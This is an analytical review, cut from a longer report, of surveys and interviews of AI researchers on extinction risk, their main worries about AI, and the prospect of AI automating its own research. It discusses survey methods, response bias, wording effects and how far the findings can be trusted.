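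The dates depend on the analysts' choices too. Each respondent gave three pairs of numbers, each a year and a probability. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve (a gamma distribution) to each person's three points, then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 50% in 2047. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. The extinction figures are simpler because they are medians and means of the numbers respondents entered.

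Those figures also varied less with the wording, with medians of 5% or 10% on all four questions. But the four wordings are very similar. The timing results suggest that many respondents had no settled estimate and formed one from whatever the question brought to mind, and they may have done the same for extinction.

### Optimists who see a chance of disaster

In 2023, 68% of respondents thought that good outcomes from high-level machine intelligence were more likely than bad ones. Yet 48% of these optimists, or about a third of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48 ≈ 0.33), gave extremely bad outcomes a chance of at least 5%. Among pessimists, 59% gave extremely good outcomes a chance of at least 5%.

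These answers are consistent. Someone who gives 65% to the two good outcomes, 20% to neutral, 10% to "on balance bad" and 5% to "extremely bad" counts as an optimist. A patient can expect an operation to succeed and still be very worried by a one-in-twenty chance of dying. Quoting only the 68% or only the 5% misrepresents these researchers.

The median probability that researchers gave to an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in the first round, in 2016, to 10% in 2022 and 2023.

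Many respondents also dismissed other people's fears. When Grace and colleagues asked 671 of them how far concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstanding AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Since 58% of all respondents put the probability of extremely bad outcomes at 5% or more, at least about one in eight must have held both views. They may think that AI is dangerous but that the public worries about the wrong things, such as robots that resent their makers.

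Another question had 1,345 respondents rate how much concern eleven scenarios deserve over the next thirty years. These five had the largest shares choosing "substantial" or "extreme" concern:

| Scenario | Substantial or extreme concern |
|---|---|
| AI makes it easy to spread false information | 86% |
| AI manipulates large-scale public opinion | 79% |
| AI lets dangerous groups make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses | 73% |
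| Authoritarian rulers use AI to control their populations | 73% |
| AI worsens economic inequality | 71% |

A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh. This ranking cannot be converted into probabilities, because a scenario may deserve concern either because it is likely or because it would be terrible. Misinformation probably ranked at the top partly because it was already common in 2023.

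Respondents were divided on two ideas that matter for arguments about extinction. The median respondent gave about even odds to the claim that if AI did nearly all research, technological progress could become more than ten times faster within five years. Respondents were more doubtful that some leading AI systems in 2043 would "take actions to attain power", the only one of eleven listed traits with a median answer below an even chance.

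### More safety research, but no agreement on speed

In 2023, 70% of respondents wanted society to give AI safety research higher priority, up from 68% in 2022 and 49% in 2016.

Grace and colleagues defined safety research as work aimed mainly at reducing AI's risks and not at improving its abilities, so a study of biased hiring software could qualify as easily as one on preventing extinction. Half of the 2023 respondents saw an added example about bias, which made no difference to their answers. The question also included no trade-offs. Researchers can easily support more money for research, and these answers don't show how many would accept slower progress or stricter rules.

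Grace and colleagues also asked more specifically about an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who warns that from a highly capable AI "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want". Of the respondents, 54% called this problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But they did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than those other problems. Some may have thought it too early to make progress, or too hard. The 54% figure is hard to reconcile with a scientist's claim in the Warwick interviews that only a small minority of the field took such concerns seriously, even allowing for the different dates and questions.

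When Grace and colleagues asked which rate of global AI progress over the next five years would make respondents "most optimistic for humanity's future", no majority favoured changing the pace.

| Preferred speed | Share |
|---|---|
| Much slower | 5% |
| Somewhat slower | 30% |
| Current speed | 27% |
| Somewhat faster | 23% |
| Much faster | 16% |

Slightly more respondents preferred faster progress (39%) than slower (35%), even though they had to assume that any change would affect all projects equally. That assumption removes a common objection to slowing down, that less careful competitors would pull ahead. Some worried respondents may have wanted faster progress because they expected it to cure diseases or solve the safety problems.

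Opinion may have changed since 2023. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. The 2023 question was about which pace would make people hopeful, and it did not mention stopping, so comparing the two results does not show whether opinion has changed.

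### Who answered and who stayed away

Only 17% of the people contacted in 2022 took part, and 15% in 2023. If worried researchers were more likely to respond, the results would overstate the field's concern.

Grace and colleagues tried to prevent this in several ways. The invitation described the topic as "the future of AI progress" and did not mention risk. In a pilot test, people were much more likely to respond if offered $50, so the researchers offered everyone that amount for a questionnaire that took a median of about 16 minutes. They also sent at least four reminders. In 2023, 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so the extinction questions did not drive many away.

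To see who was missing, the team looked up public information on 369 people who had responded and 589 who had not. Researchers in industry were 61% as common among the respondents as among the non-respondents, and women were 66% as common. People with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to respond as the average. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, speculated that the survey would attract junior people, who have less email to answer. The citation figures support that, but seniority had little effect on how likely respondents thought extremely bad outcomes were.

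The shortage of industry researchers could matter more, since companies build the most capable systems. The industry researchers who responded had a median of at least 5% on the risk questions, as did academics. People who had studied in Asia were also somewhat under-represented, which lowers the overall figure because they gave higher estimates of extinction or disempowerment.

The best evidence that the sample was not full of activists is the answers of respondents who had thought little about the subject. Only 10.3% of respondents said they had given "a great deal" of thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines. AI Impacts reports that among those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little", the median probability of extinction or similar disempowerment was still 5%. People worried enough to seek out the survey would be unlikely to say they had thought so little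 about it.

This does not account for sceptics who refused to take part. One of them, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. Grace mentions a tiny informal poll suggesting that about a tenth of non-respondents might have stayed away because of their opinions, though she thinks this unlikely.

A rough calculation shows how many such sceptics it would take to lower the median. Suppose they would all have given extremely bad outcomes a probability below 5%, and that everyone else invited resembles the respondents, 58% of whom gave 5% or more. If sceptics made up a share *s* of those invited, the overall share giving at least 5% would be 0.58 × (1 − *s*), which falls below half when *s* exceeds about 14%. The median would therefore still be 5% if a tenth of those invited had stayed away for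 this reason, but not if more than about one in seven had.

Self-selection can have a much larger effect when people know the subject in advance. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* asked the audience at a Harvard event on the topic a version of the first extinction question. Before the event, the audience's median answer was between 40% and 60%. This audience seems very different from the AI Impacts respondents, and the paper attributes the difference between its answers and those of AI researchers partly to self-selection, and also to changes in wording and the two years or more between the surveys.

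These surveys also have a selection effect that no invitation letter can remove, because people who expect little from AI are less likely to make a career of it. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) warns that expert surveys may therefore over-represent researchers who are optimistic about the field's potential. Such optimism could lead researchers to expect powerful AI sooner but also to expect less harm from it, so its net effect on their estimates of extinction risk is unclear.

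Mitchell also criticised the survey for leaving out the main conferences on AI ethics, FAccT and AIES. When Grace and colleagues expanded the survey from two venues to six, authors from the new venues answered similarly to those from the old ones. But all six venues publish mainly technical work, so this comparison does not show what ethics researchers would have said.

### Funding and leading questions

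Open Philanthropy and the Survival and Flourishing Fund paid for the research. Open Philanthropy has promoted the effective altruism movement, and AI Impacts has also received money from Effective Altruism Funds. According to Scientific American, these links led some researchers to suspect that the movement's concern with extinction had shaped the questions. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a communications researcher, said that some people in AI were uncomfortable with the focus on extinction because they thought it came at the expense of other issues.

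Grace replies that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so her team has little reason to please any particular funder. The team paid much of the money to respondents to reduce bias, and she thinks it would be strange to spend $100,000 on that and then bias the survey deliberately. She has also written a well-known list of arguments against the view that AI will drive humanity extinct.

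These are reasonable answers to a charge of rigging, and outsiders can check the analysis because the data and questions are public. Funding more plausibly influences the choice of subject. A funder worried about extinction will pay for a survey about it, and the survey will produce headlines about extinction even if everyone involved is honest. Grace does not deny having that interest, but says it is important to know whether most AI researchers share the concern, and that at least one survey should cover the question.

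Dietterich objected to the questions themselves. He said many were "asked from the AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective", and he disliked having to assume that high-level machine intelligence will be built, which not every researcher accepts. He argued that with this assumption, almost any result could support an alarming conclusion.

The criticism applies to the long-run question, whose 5% median is conditional on such machines existing. A researcher who thinks they have a 50% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they do, puts the overall risk from them at 2.5%. The three extinction questions do not include this assumption, and their medians were no lower. However, respondents answered them after the long-run question, so they had already spent time imagining such machines.

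Grace's team checked for one way the survey could have led respondents. Half of them rated everyday dangers such as misinformation and inequality before the survey mentioned extinction, even as an example. This makes it harder to argue that everyone started the survey thinking about catastrophe.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it emphasised "baseless speculation about human extinction" without specifying how extinction would happen, and that this draws attention away from more urgent problems. The version of the question about losing control of AI includes a mechanism, though it describes it very vaguely, and had the highest median answer of the three. A detailed scenario might have lowered the estimates, because each added detail makes a scenario less probable, or raised them,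 because details make it more vivid.

### What an answer of 5% means

Dietterich also doubted that respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". The whole survey took about 16 minutes, which is too short for such an analysis, and respondents did not have to justify their numbers.

People who are not used to small probabilities may write 5% when they mean something far smaller. In an experiment that Grace and colleagues cite, Karger and colleagues asked some college graduates an ordinary question about existential risk from AI. Others first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying from a lightning strike, and then answered in the form "1 in X". The second group's estimates were nearly a million times lower.

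Grace gives several reasons to think AI researchers did not make this mistake. Someone who means 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many respondents gave 10% or much more, and it is hard to believe they were all trying to write a tiny fraction. Respondents who had thought a lot about the subject, and so had more practice with such probabilities, gave similar or somewhat higher answers. Finally, the effect has appeared in only one study.

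Her first point is persuasive about slips of the pen, but if examples of rare events can change people's answers as much as they did in the experiment, those people may not have had a definite probability in mind. AI researchers have more mathematical training than most graduates, so they may be less susceptible, but nobody has repeated the experiment on them. Until someone does, the 5% figure is better evidence that researchers won't rule out a disaster than that its probability is near one in twenty.

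Grace, of AI Impacts, calls the forecasts rough estimates and thinks urgent, dedicated analysis would often be a better response than relying on the exact numbers. She gives two reasons for collecting them. First, people often used to say that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and the survey disproved that. Second, governments have to act on some guess about the future, and the guesses of thousands of informed people may be better than the unstated assumptions of whoever is in charge.

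Grace also acknowledges that respondents' answers may cover outcomes other than extinction. The three extinction questions include "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment", and the long-run question mentions extinction only as an example of an extremely bad outcome. Some respondents wrote that they had other disasters in mind. A researcher who thinks it fairly likely that AI systems will end up making all the important decisions, but very unlikely that they will kill everyone, could truthfully answer 10%. Newspapers would report that answer as a 10% chance of extinction. Grace thinks literal extinction may account for a small share of the probability.

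### Polls with other wordings

Other surveys of AI researchers have produced different estimates. In 2019, machine learning researchers answered a version of the long-run question for *Forecasting AI Progress: Evidence from a Survey of Machine Learning Researchers*, and their median probability for extremely bad outcomes was lower, at 2%. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the 2019 survey team reworded or altered many of the questions, so the lower figure may not reflect a difference in belief.

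In 2022, Michael and colleagues polled natural language processing researchers. They asked whether it was plausible that decisions made by AI could cause a catastrophe this century "at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war", but did not ask for a probability. Of the respondents, 36% agreed and 64% disagreed.

An all-out nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so this threshold is lower than extinction. Yet only a minority agreed with the statement, while a majority in the AI Impacts survey of the same year gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The statement covers only catastrophes caused by AI decisions before the end of the century, so it leaves out people who use AI to build weapons. "Plausible" also has no fixed meaning, and two researchers who both put the chance at 5% might answer differently. The poll therefore cannot show that language researchers were less worried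 than other AI researchers, but it does show that a sizeable minority took such a catastrophe seriously before ChatGPT existed.

O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) argue in *What are AI researchers worried about?* that surveys asking for predictions hide how uncertain and varied research is. They instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their attitudes.

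## A survey that asked AI researchers what worries them most

In the summer of 2024, O'Donovan and colleagues, who study science and technology at University College London, asked AI researchers an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" Only 3.4% of the answers concerned existential risk. This is compatible with the AI Impacts surveys, in which the median probability of extinction or something similarly bad was at least 5%. A researcher can give a terrible outcome a 5% chance and still worry more about something else.

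### From 99,516 invitations to 4,260 respondents

The UCL team found researchers to survey through arXiv, a website where scientists share papers, often before a journal has accepted them. It collected papers from January 2020 to February 2024 on AI, machine learning, computer vision and language, which had 165,226 authors in total. It emailed a random 99,516 of them, sent two reminders and offered no payment.

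| Stage | People | Share of those invited |
|---|---|---|
| Invited | 99,516 | 100% |
| Started the survey | 7,595 | 7.6% |
| Finished it | 5,318 | 5.3% |
| Included in the analysis | 4,260 | 4.3% |
| Answered the open question | 3,718 | 3.7% |

O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6%, which counts everyone who started the survey. They analysed answers from 4,260 of 99,516 people, or about 4.3%. They kept only completed surveys from people who had clicked "yes" on the consent form. This removed about a fifth of the completed surveys, a surprisingly large loss that they do not explain.

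AI Impacts contrasts a 4% response rate for the UCL survey with 15% for its own 2023 survey. The comparison is a little unfair, because the 15% includes everyone who answered at least one question, and the closest UCL figure is 7.6%. Counting only people who reached the end, AI Impacts had 14% and UCL 5.3%. AI Impacts still did much better, and it also investigated who had not responded. It cites an analysis of earlier surveys that suggests a rate of about 10% for mailing lists of more than 20,000 people, so UCL's result is low but not extraordinary.

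O'Donovan and colleagues assume there was some self-selection, though nobody knows which way it skewed the answers. Because the analysis includes only about 4% of the invited researchers, a gap of one or two percentage points between two worries is weak evidence of a difference across the whole field.

The UCL respondents were also more mixed than the conference authors AI Impacts invited. They included scientists from other fields who use AI as a tool and social scientists who study it. Three quarters said their job mostly involved AI, and 77% worked at universities or research organisations. They came from 92 countries, but the questionnaire was only in English, and just 8% of those who named a country worked in China.

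### Fifty kinds of worry

The team first tried to sort the 3,718 answers with topic-modelling software, which did not help, so it sorted them by hand. One researcher read a tenth of the answers and drew up 65 categories, or codes. After discussion the team settled on 51, including one for answers that fitted nowhere, and gave each answer up to three codes. These are ten of them:

| Code | Share of answers |
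|---|---|
| Malicious use | 10.6% |
| Misuse | 9.9% |
| Misinformation | 8.8% |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% |
| Public misunderstanding of AI | 5.4% |
| Hype | 5.1% |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% |
| Existential risk | 3.4% |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% |
| Disempowerment | 1.0% |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with roughly 126 answers. One respondent wrote that the danger was people using much "more 'stupid' AI" for their own benefit, not a superintelligent machine gone rogue. Others worried about electricity use, the loss of their own skills, or a flood of low-quality text and images. About one in seventy said nothing worried them.

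The two largest codes are hard to tell apart. "Malicious use" means deliberate harm, and "misuse" means incorrect or inappropriate use. But the sample answer for misuse describes a powerful tool "in the wrong hands", which sounds deliberate. Karanam, the survey's main coder, acknowledges in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that subjective judgement shaped the categories. O'Donovan and colleagues do not report how often a second coder would have made the same choices.

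### How the 3.4% depends on the codes

Three other codes are closely related to existential risk. "Alignment and control" covers the fear that AI will not act on human values or stay under human control. "Advanced AI" covers superintelligent or sentient systems, and "disempowerment" covers the loss of human agency or meaning. Together with existential risk, they add up to 10.4%, almost the same as malicious use.

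An answer could have several codes, so that total may count some people more than once. The share of answers with at least one of the four codes is between 4.0% and 10.4%. It would be 4.0% if all of those answers had the most common code, and 10.4% if none had more than one of the four.

Malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use add up to 26.8%, and O'Donovan and colleagues report that nearly 25% of answers had at least one of these codes, which means few answers had more than one. If the four codes about advanced AI overlapped as little, they would cover a bit less than 10% of answers, about as many as misuse alone. Combining the codes about use but not those about advanced AI therefore makes worry about advanced AI look rarer than it was.

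The broader figure has a problem too, because not everyone counted in it feared a catastrophe. The sample answer for "advanced AI" only describes artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "the most interesting one". Someone concerned about alignment may have been thinking of a hospital's software rather than the end of civilisation.

The narrow figure, on the other hand, leaves out catastrophes that people could cause with AI. Fear of an engineered pandemic would probably be classed as malicious use, and fear of a war between rival powers as geopolitics. Karanam writes that few of those who mentioned misuse gave a specific case, so even recounting the answers could not show how many had a worldwide disaster in mind. The 3.4% is best understood as the share whose single greatest worry was recognisably an AI catastrophe.

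Karanam also warns that the figure "doesn't tell the full story". The share was about the same in universities and industry, and more researchers were worried about alignment or control. Karanam concludes that the language of existential risk has spread well beyond a niche in Silicon Valley, even though few researchers called it their main worry.

### The greatest worry and the probability

Asking researchers to name their main worry has them rank dangers against each other, while asking for a probability has them rate one danger by itself. Suppose a hundred researchers all think AI has a 5% chance of causing human extinction and is certain to cause a flood of misinformation. If 97 of them name misinformation as their main worry and three name extinction, UCL's method gives 3%, the share who named extinction, and AI Impacts' method gives 5%, the median probability of extinction.

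The UCL result would not have surprised Grace, of AI Impacts. In her experience, AI researchers commonly express more concern about issues other than extinction, and her 2023 survey fits that pattern.

The two results are compatible, but they need explaining. If respondents ranked dangers by probability times severity, almost all of them would put a 5% chance of extinction ahead of fake news. So they must either be ranking dangers in some other way, perhaps by how soon they expect the harm or how often they see it, or not mean 5% as a literal estimate.

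The second possibility has some support. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside an AI laboratory can use a 10% chance of doom as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, while outsiders hear a safety warning. A researcher who writes 5% and means "I can't rule it out" might well name job losses as the main worry. The two surveys cannot settle this because they had different respondents. A survey that put both questions to the same people and asked them to explain any mismatch would give better evidence.

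O'Donovan and colleagues defend their question partly by arguing that asking researchers for a probability treats them as if they had privileged access to the future and leaves no room for people who see the risks in other terms. They also point out that the organisation behind the AI Impacts surveys focuses on existential risk. Their own question does not mention extinction or any other danger, so respondents have to choose the subject themselves.

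Grace argues for probabilities partly on the grounds that governments need some estimate to act on. AI Impacts also had test respondents talk through the questionnaire aloud, to find out how they understood the questions. Another argument for probabilities is that a question about the single greatest worry can miss a danger altogether if everyone ranks it second.

UCL's question therefore seems the better guide to what researchers would bring up in a conversation about AI, but it doesn't measure how many of them think a catastrophe is possible. O'Donovan and colleagues go too far when they take the answers as a sign that researchers see AI as "normal technology" rather than a potential superintelligence. Someone who names unemployment may expect superintelligent machines to cause it, and about half of the respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable.

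The same problem affects their advice that policymakers and researchers should work on present harms "rather than speculating on future potential risks". Most respondents put other worries first, but the survey did not find that they wanted anyone to neglect the rest.

The answers are also old by the field's standards. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) notes that the survey predates reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering.

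### What the respondents wanted done

Two thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for their effects in the real world. This surprised O'Donovan and colleagues, because developers have often found it easy to pass responsibility on to users. The share is also higher than respondents' worries would suggest, since a quarter of those were about what users do. But the statement did not specify a penalty or whether engineers or their employers should be responsible, so researchers who want companies to pay for accidents could agree with it, as could those who only think developers should have a conscience.

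On training data, respondents had to choose between actual rules, so their answers are more informative. Only a quarter thought AI companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted companies to get the creator's permission or offer a way to opt out. Among academics, 47% supported requiring explicit permission, compared with 43% of researchers in industry, so those whose employers might bear the cost were almost as strict.

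A majority of respondents thought the technology industry has too much influence over the priorities of AI research. Since most of them worked at universities, this may partly be a complaint about academia's own loss of influence. On public funding, respondents favoured healthcare and education and were much less enthusiastic about military AI.

Most also wanted advanced AI models to be open source. The questionnaire did not define the term, but it usually means that anyone can download a model and change it. Open models would weaken the industry's hold on research but make malicious use, the respondents' most common worry, harder to prevent. The biosecurity experts surveyed by Williams and colleagues expected safeguards, including keeping the most capable models proprietary, to lower the risk of an epidemic. AI researchers who support open models may think the danger is small or may fear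 concentrated power more, but the published answers do not show which.

Researchers were divided on how fast AI development should go. According to Tech Brew, four in ten disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, and 29% agreed. In the AI Impacts survey of 2023, slightly more researchers preferred faster progress than slower. The surveys' wording could explain the different results, since someone content with the current pace would reject "as quickly as possible" without wanting a slowdown.

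### Researchers who think general AI is inevitable

Of the respondents, 51% agreed that AGI is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% neither agreed nor disagreed. The questionnaire gave no definition of AGI and no date, so someone who expects it in five years and someone who expects it in two hundred could both agree. Respondents could also agree without believing that today's methods will lead to AGI. O'Donovan and colleagues cite an email or web poll of members of a professional body for AI researchers, in which 76% of the 475 who answered thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely to produce AGI.

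Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were much more likely to want development to go as fast as possible, and they saw more benefits relative to risks. Five percent of them named existential risk or alignment as their main worry, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Hype was the main worry for 2% of them and 10% of those who disagreed.

Researchers who believed that AGI will come were more likely both to want faster progress and to name existential risk or alignment as a concern. Only one in twenty of them named either concern, however, so the two groups could barely overlap. Believing that AGI will come makes both its possible gains and its possible losses look larger. Some believers may also think delay is pointless if nobody can prevent AGI. These are correlations from one survey, and a researcher's general enthusiasm for AI could produce both the belief and the wish for speed.

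The link with hype suggests that researchers disagree about catastrophe partly because they disagree about what AI will be able to do. Someone who doubts that AGI will ever exist has little reason to fear losing control of it, and may see that fear as hype.

### Researchers and the public agree more about harms than benefits

O'Donovan and colleagues copied some of their questions from 2023 surveys of the British public. Researchers were far more positive about AI than the public was. 87% of researchers thought its benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the public. Fewer than 1% of researchers, but 36% of the public, thought AI could not have a positive effect on people's lives.

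Researchers and the public chose the same top three harms from a list: disinformation, the use of personal data without consent, and cybercrime. Disinformation was chosen by 77% of researchers and 68% of the public, and the use of personal data by 65% and 71%, according to Santa Cruz Works' *AI's Promise and Peril*, which summarises a report in *Nature*. In the United States, the public and AI experts are also both highly concerned about inaccurate information, though the public worries more than the experts about job losses, according to the Pew Research Center's *Views of risks, opportunities and regulation of AI*. The British figures compare one country's public with researchers worldwide, but the UCL team found no substantial difference between its British respondents and the others.

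Some apparent gaps between the public and researchers arise because more of the public have no opinion. For example, 37% of the public and 47% of researchers wanted AI companies to get explicit permission for training data, but a quarter of the public answered "don't know", compared with 5% of researchers. Among those with an opinion, the share is about 49% in both groups (37 ÷ 75 and 47 ÷ 95).

An earlier American study found a similar pattern. *AI scientists' and lay publics' views of AI's social impacts* (Bao, Calice and Brossard, 2025) compared survey answers from 2,352 AI scientists with the public's. It used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that sorts people into groups with similar patterns of answers. The lead author had already analysed the scientists' answers in a doctoral dissertation, *Scientists' Perspectives on the Social Impacts and Regulations of Artificial Intelligence*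 (Bao, 2022). The table shows the 2025 results, as O'Donovan and colleagues quote them, beside the dissertation's.

| View of AI | Scientists (2025) | Public (2025) | Scientists (2022 dissertation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent: high risks, high benefits | 40.9% | 21.2% | 41% |
| Positive: low risks, high benefits | 20.6% | 4.4% | 23% |
| Sceptical: high risks, low benefits | 9.5% | 25.3% | 21% |
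| Ambiguous: medium risks and benefits | 28.8% | 45.9% | 9% |
| Indifferent: low risks, low benefits | 0.2% | 3.1% | 6% |

In both analyses, about 41% of scientists saw high risks and high benefits, so this finding seems reliable. The share of sceptics is much less certain because it halved from one analysis to the next. A change of method may explain the difference. The dissertation used a related method, latent class analysis, and sorted scientists and the public separately, but suggested combining them in future.

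In the dissertation, scientists and the public differed more about AI's economic benefits than about two of its risks. On a scale from 1 to 7, scientists on average rated the chance that AI would strengthen the American economy at 5.2, and the public rated it at 3.7. Scientists rated the chance that AI would give some people too much power at 5.2 and the public at 5.1, and both groups rated the chance that it would threaten personal liberties at 4.6. The public answered in early 2020 and the scientists in spring 2022, so events in between could explain some of the difference.

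The "high risks" used to form these groups were inequality, concentrated power, threats to liberty and lost jobs. None of these is catastrophic, and extinction was not among the items, so the 41% is not evidence that AI researchers fear a global disaster. It does show that researchers who expect great benefits from AI often expect serious harm as well, as many of the optimists in the AI Impacts survey did.

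Political values mattered, as they had among nanoscientists. Bao found that conservative AI scientists saw less risk and more benefit than liberal ones. Those who agreed that scientists know best what is good for the public also saw less risk and more benefit. Yet values, news habits, age, research field and the other measured factors together explained only about 10% of the variation in perceived risk.

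On average, the scientists disagreed that advancing AI quickly matters more than protecting society from its unknown risks, rating the statement 2.3 on a scale from 1 to 5. Even the group with the most positive view of AI rated it 2.7. The scientists also thought existing rules were less adequate for AI's applications than for AI research. Similarly, nanoscientists had been slightly more willing to regulate companies than universities.

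Three quarters of the scientists in Bao's survey wanted citizens to have a say in American rules for AI, whereas scientists in the Warwick interviews hardly mentioned the public. *Visions, values, voices* (2025), the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's first full report on the UCL survey, found that AI researchers wanted the public involved "downstream, not upstream". They would welcome public views on how people use AI, but were less keen on public involvement earlier, when researchers and companies decide what to build.

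## Interviews with AI researchers on automating AI research

Respondents to the 2023 AI Impacts survey were divided on whether technological progress would speed up dramatically if AI did nearly all research. Field, Douglas and Krueger looked at AI research itself, where this might happen first. They interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 and published the results in March 2026.

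The research team invited 182 people, of whom 25 (about 14%) took part. Nine worked at universities, seven at frontier AI companies (those that build the most capable general models), three elsewhere in industry and two at non-profits. The other four had left frontier companies. Field, who had earlier surveyed experts about existential risk, conducted the interviews. The sample was not random, because the team looked for prominent researchers with varied opinions, including contrarian ones, and asked interviewees to recommend people who might disagree with them.

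Before the 2025 interviews, two smaller studies had examined the automation of AI research. For Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?*, five current or former company researchers imagined that everyone at their company had 30 AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. The eight researchers in Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* (2024) expected AI to take over engineering tasks more easily than the search for new ideas. The 2025 interviews dealt at length with risk and policy.

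### How AI could speed up its own improvement

In this scenario, an AI system that is good at AI research helps build a system that is even better at it, which then helps build the next one. This feedback loop is called recursive self-improvement. If each round were faster and brought a larger improvement than the last, the result would be an intelligence explosion, which the interview script defined as growth in AI's abilities "beyond our comprehension" that eventually needs no human help.

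Interviewees mostly agreed about how the automation of AI research would begin. AI tools would first make human researchers faster. Then AI would take over parts of the research while people chose the direction, and finally AI systems would run whole research projects alone. A professor in China expected that at this last stage "the human will become the bottleneck" and that companies would try to remove people from the process.

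Almost all the interviewees accepted that AI can help to improve AI, but they disagreed about whether the improvements would compound into a runaway process, and how soon.

### Why automated research worried them

In 18 of the 25 interviews, researchers said that automating AI research would amplify every other risk from AI. "It just speeds up other threat models", as one put it. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) points out that AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while someone has to manufacture a vaccine and give it to each patient. If AI's abilities grew faster, a virus could spread long before a vaccine reached patients.

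Seventeen interviewees feared that AI would develop faster than people and institutions could understand or control it. Six worried about concentrated power, because the first company or country to automate AI research could use it to keep extending its lead. Six mentioned that people might lose their jobs or their relevance, and three mentioned that commercial pressure would take priority over safety.

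The figure of 18 is probably due in part to the questionnaire. One question asked whether automated research would create risks or "significantly" amplify other ones, so the question already contained the most common answer. Interviewees had also spent most of the conversation on automated research before comparing it with other dangers. When O'Donovan and colleagues let researchers choose the subject, few answers concerned advanced AI in general.

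### Limits of computing power, data and judgement

Sixteen of the 25 interviewees doubted, for technical reasons, that growth would be explosive. Eighteen thought automated research would amplify other risks, so at least nine people held both views. The two views are compatible, since society would have less time to prepare even if AI research only doubled in speed. Only two people clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself.

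Eleven interviewees discussed computing power as a possible limit. AI researchers test ideas by training models, which requires scarce chips, so a million automated researchers might spend most of their time waiting for chips to become available. Five interviewees made a similar point about data.

Fifteen interviewees distinguished between carrying out research and deciding what to research, and often expected the deciding to be harder to automate. A PhD student doubted that current language models could produce "groundbreaking paradigm shifting ideas". Two others thought that AI could easily produce plenty of ideas but would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. Experienced scientists struggle with this too, and nobody has a set of correct judgements to train a model on.

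Chan and colleagues frame the dispute about runaway growth in terms of a single number, *r*, the returns to research effort. Once AI does all the research, each improvement enlarges the AI workforce, but new ideas become harder to find. If *r* is below 1, the second effect is stronger and progress slows. If *r* is 1, the pace stays constant, and above 1 it accelerates. Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three subfields of AI. If *r* stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, AI progress would be ten times faster after about a year and a half.

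Sceptics argue that another bottleneck would limit progress, and the evidence on whether computing power is that bottleneck is inconclusive. If larger models need proportionally larger experiments, the limited data suggest that better software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion. If small experiments are a good guide to what works in large models, computing power is less of an obstacle. AI companies hold much of the data that could settle this.

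### The divide between companies and universities

Every researcher at a frontier company reported regular discussions of AI self-improvement at work, and most saw a clear path to it from existing methods. University researchers had often given it little thought, and several thought it would require a conceptual breakthrough. Most of the interviewees who had little concern about the risks were academics.

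The interviewees offered four explanations. First, people inside the companies had watched AI overcome one predicted barrier after another. Second, researchers who believe in the technology tend to leave universities and join the companies. Third, academics may worry about their reputation or funding. One interviewee said that an academic who talks about an intelligence explosion risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and another mentioned a fear of losing funding. Fourth, sceptics pointed out that companies have a reason to exaggerate because they have to impress investors.

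None of these explanations has been properly tested, and some are convenient for the people who gave them, since company staff can credit their own view to evidence and sceptics can credit it to money. The four interviewees who had left frontier companies had once chosen to work there and had seen the progress from inside. If selection or experience explained the companies' view, these four should agree with current staff, but their views on the path to automation were mixed. This is consistent with incentives mattering, or with people leaving when they stop sharing the company's view, but four people are too few to decide between these explanations.

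Some interviewees did not fit this divide. A professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, and a company researcher criticised the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected gradual change. Interviewees who knew Chinese AI research described widespread scepticism there, even though Chinese companies build advanced models. "They just want to use AI to make some money", said the professor in China. The divide may instead be between a few leading Western companies and almost everyone else, but the study has too few international interviewees to show this.

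The subject has since become more respectable at universities. Field (2026) reports in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor* that a leading machine learning conference held a workshop on it that year. Chan and colleagues' paper has authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as prominent academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

### Red lines or reporting

A red line is a limit, agreed in advance, that should trigger a strong response from developers or governments when crossed. The nineteen interviewees with an identifiable position on red lines for automated AI research were divided, and even supporters saw problems with them.

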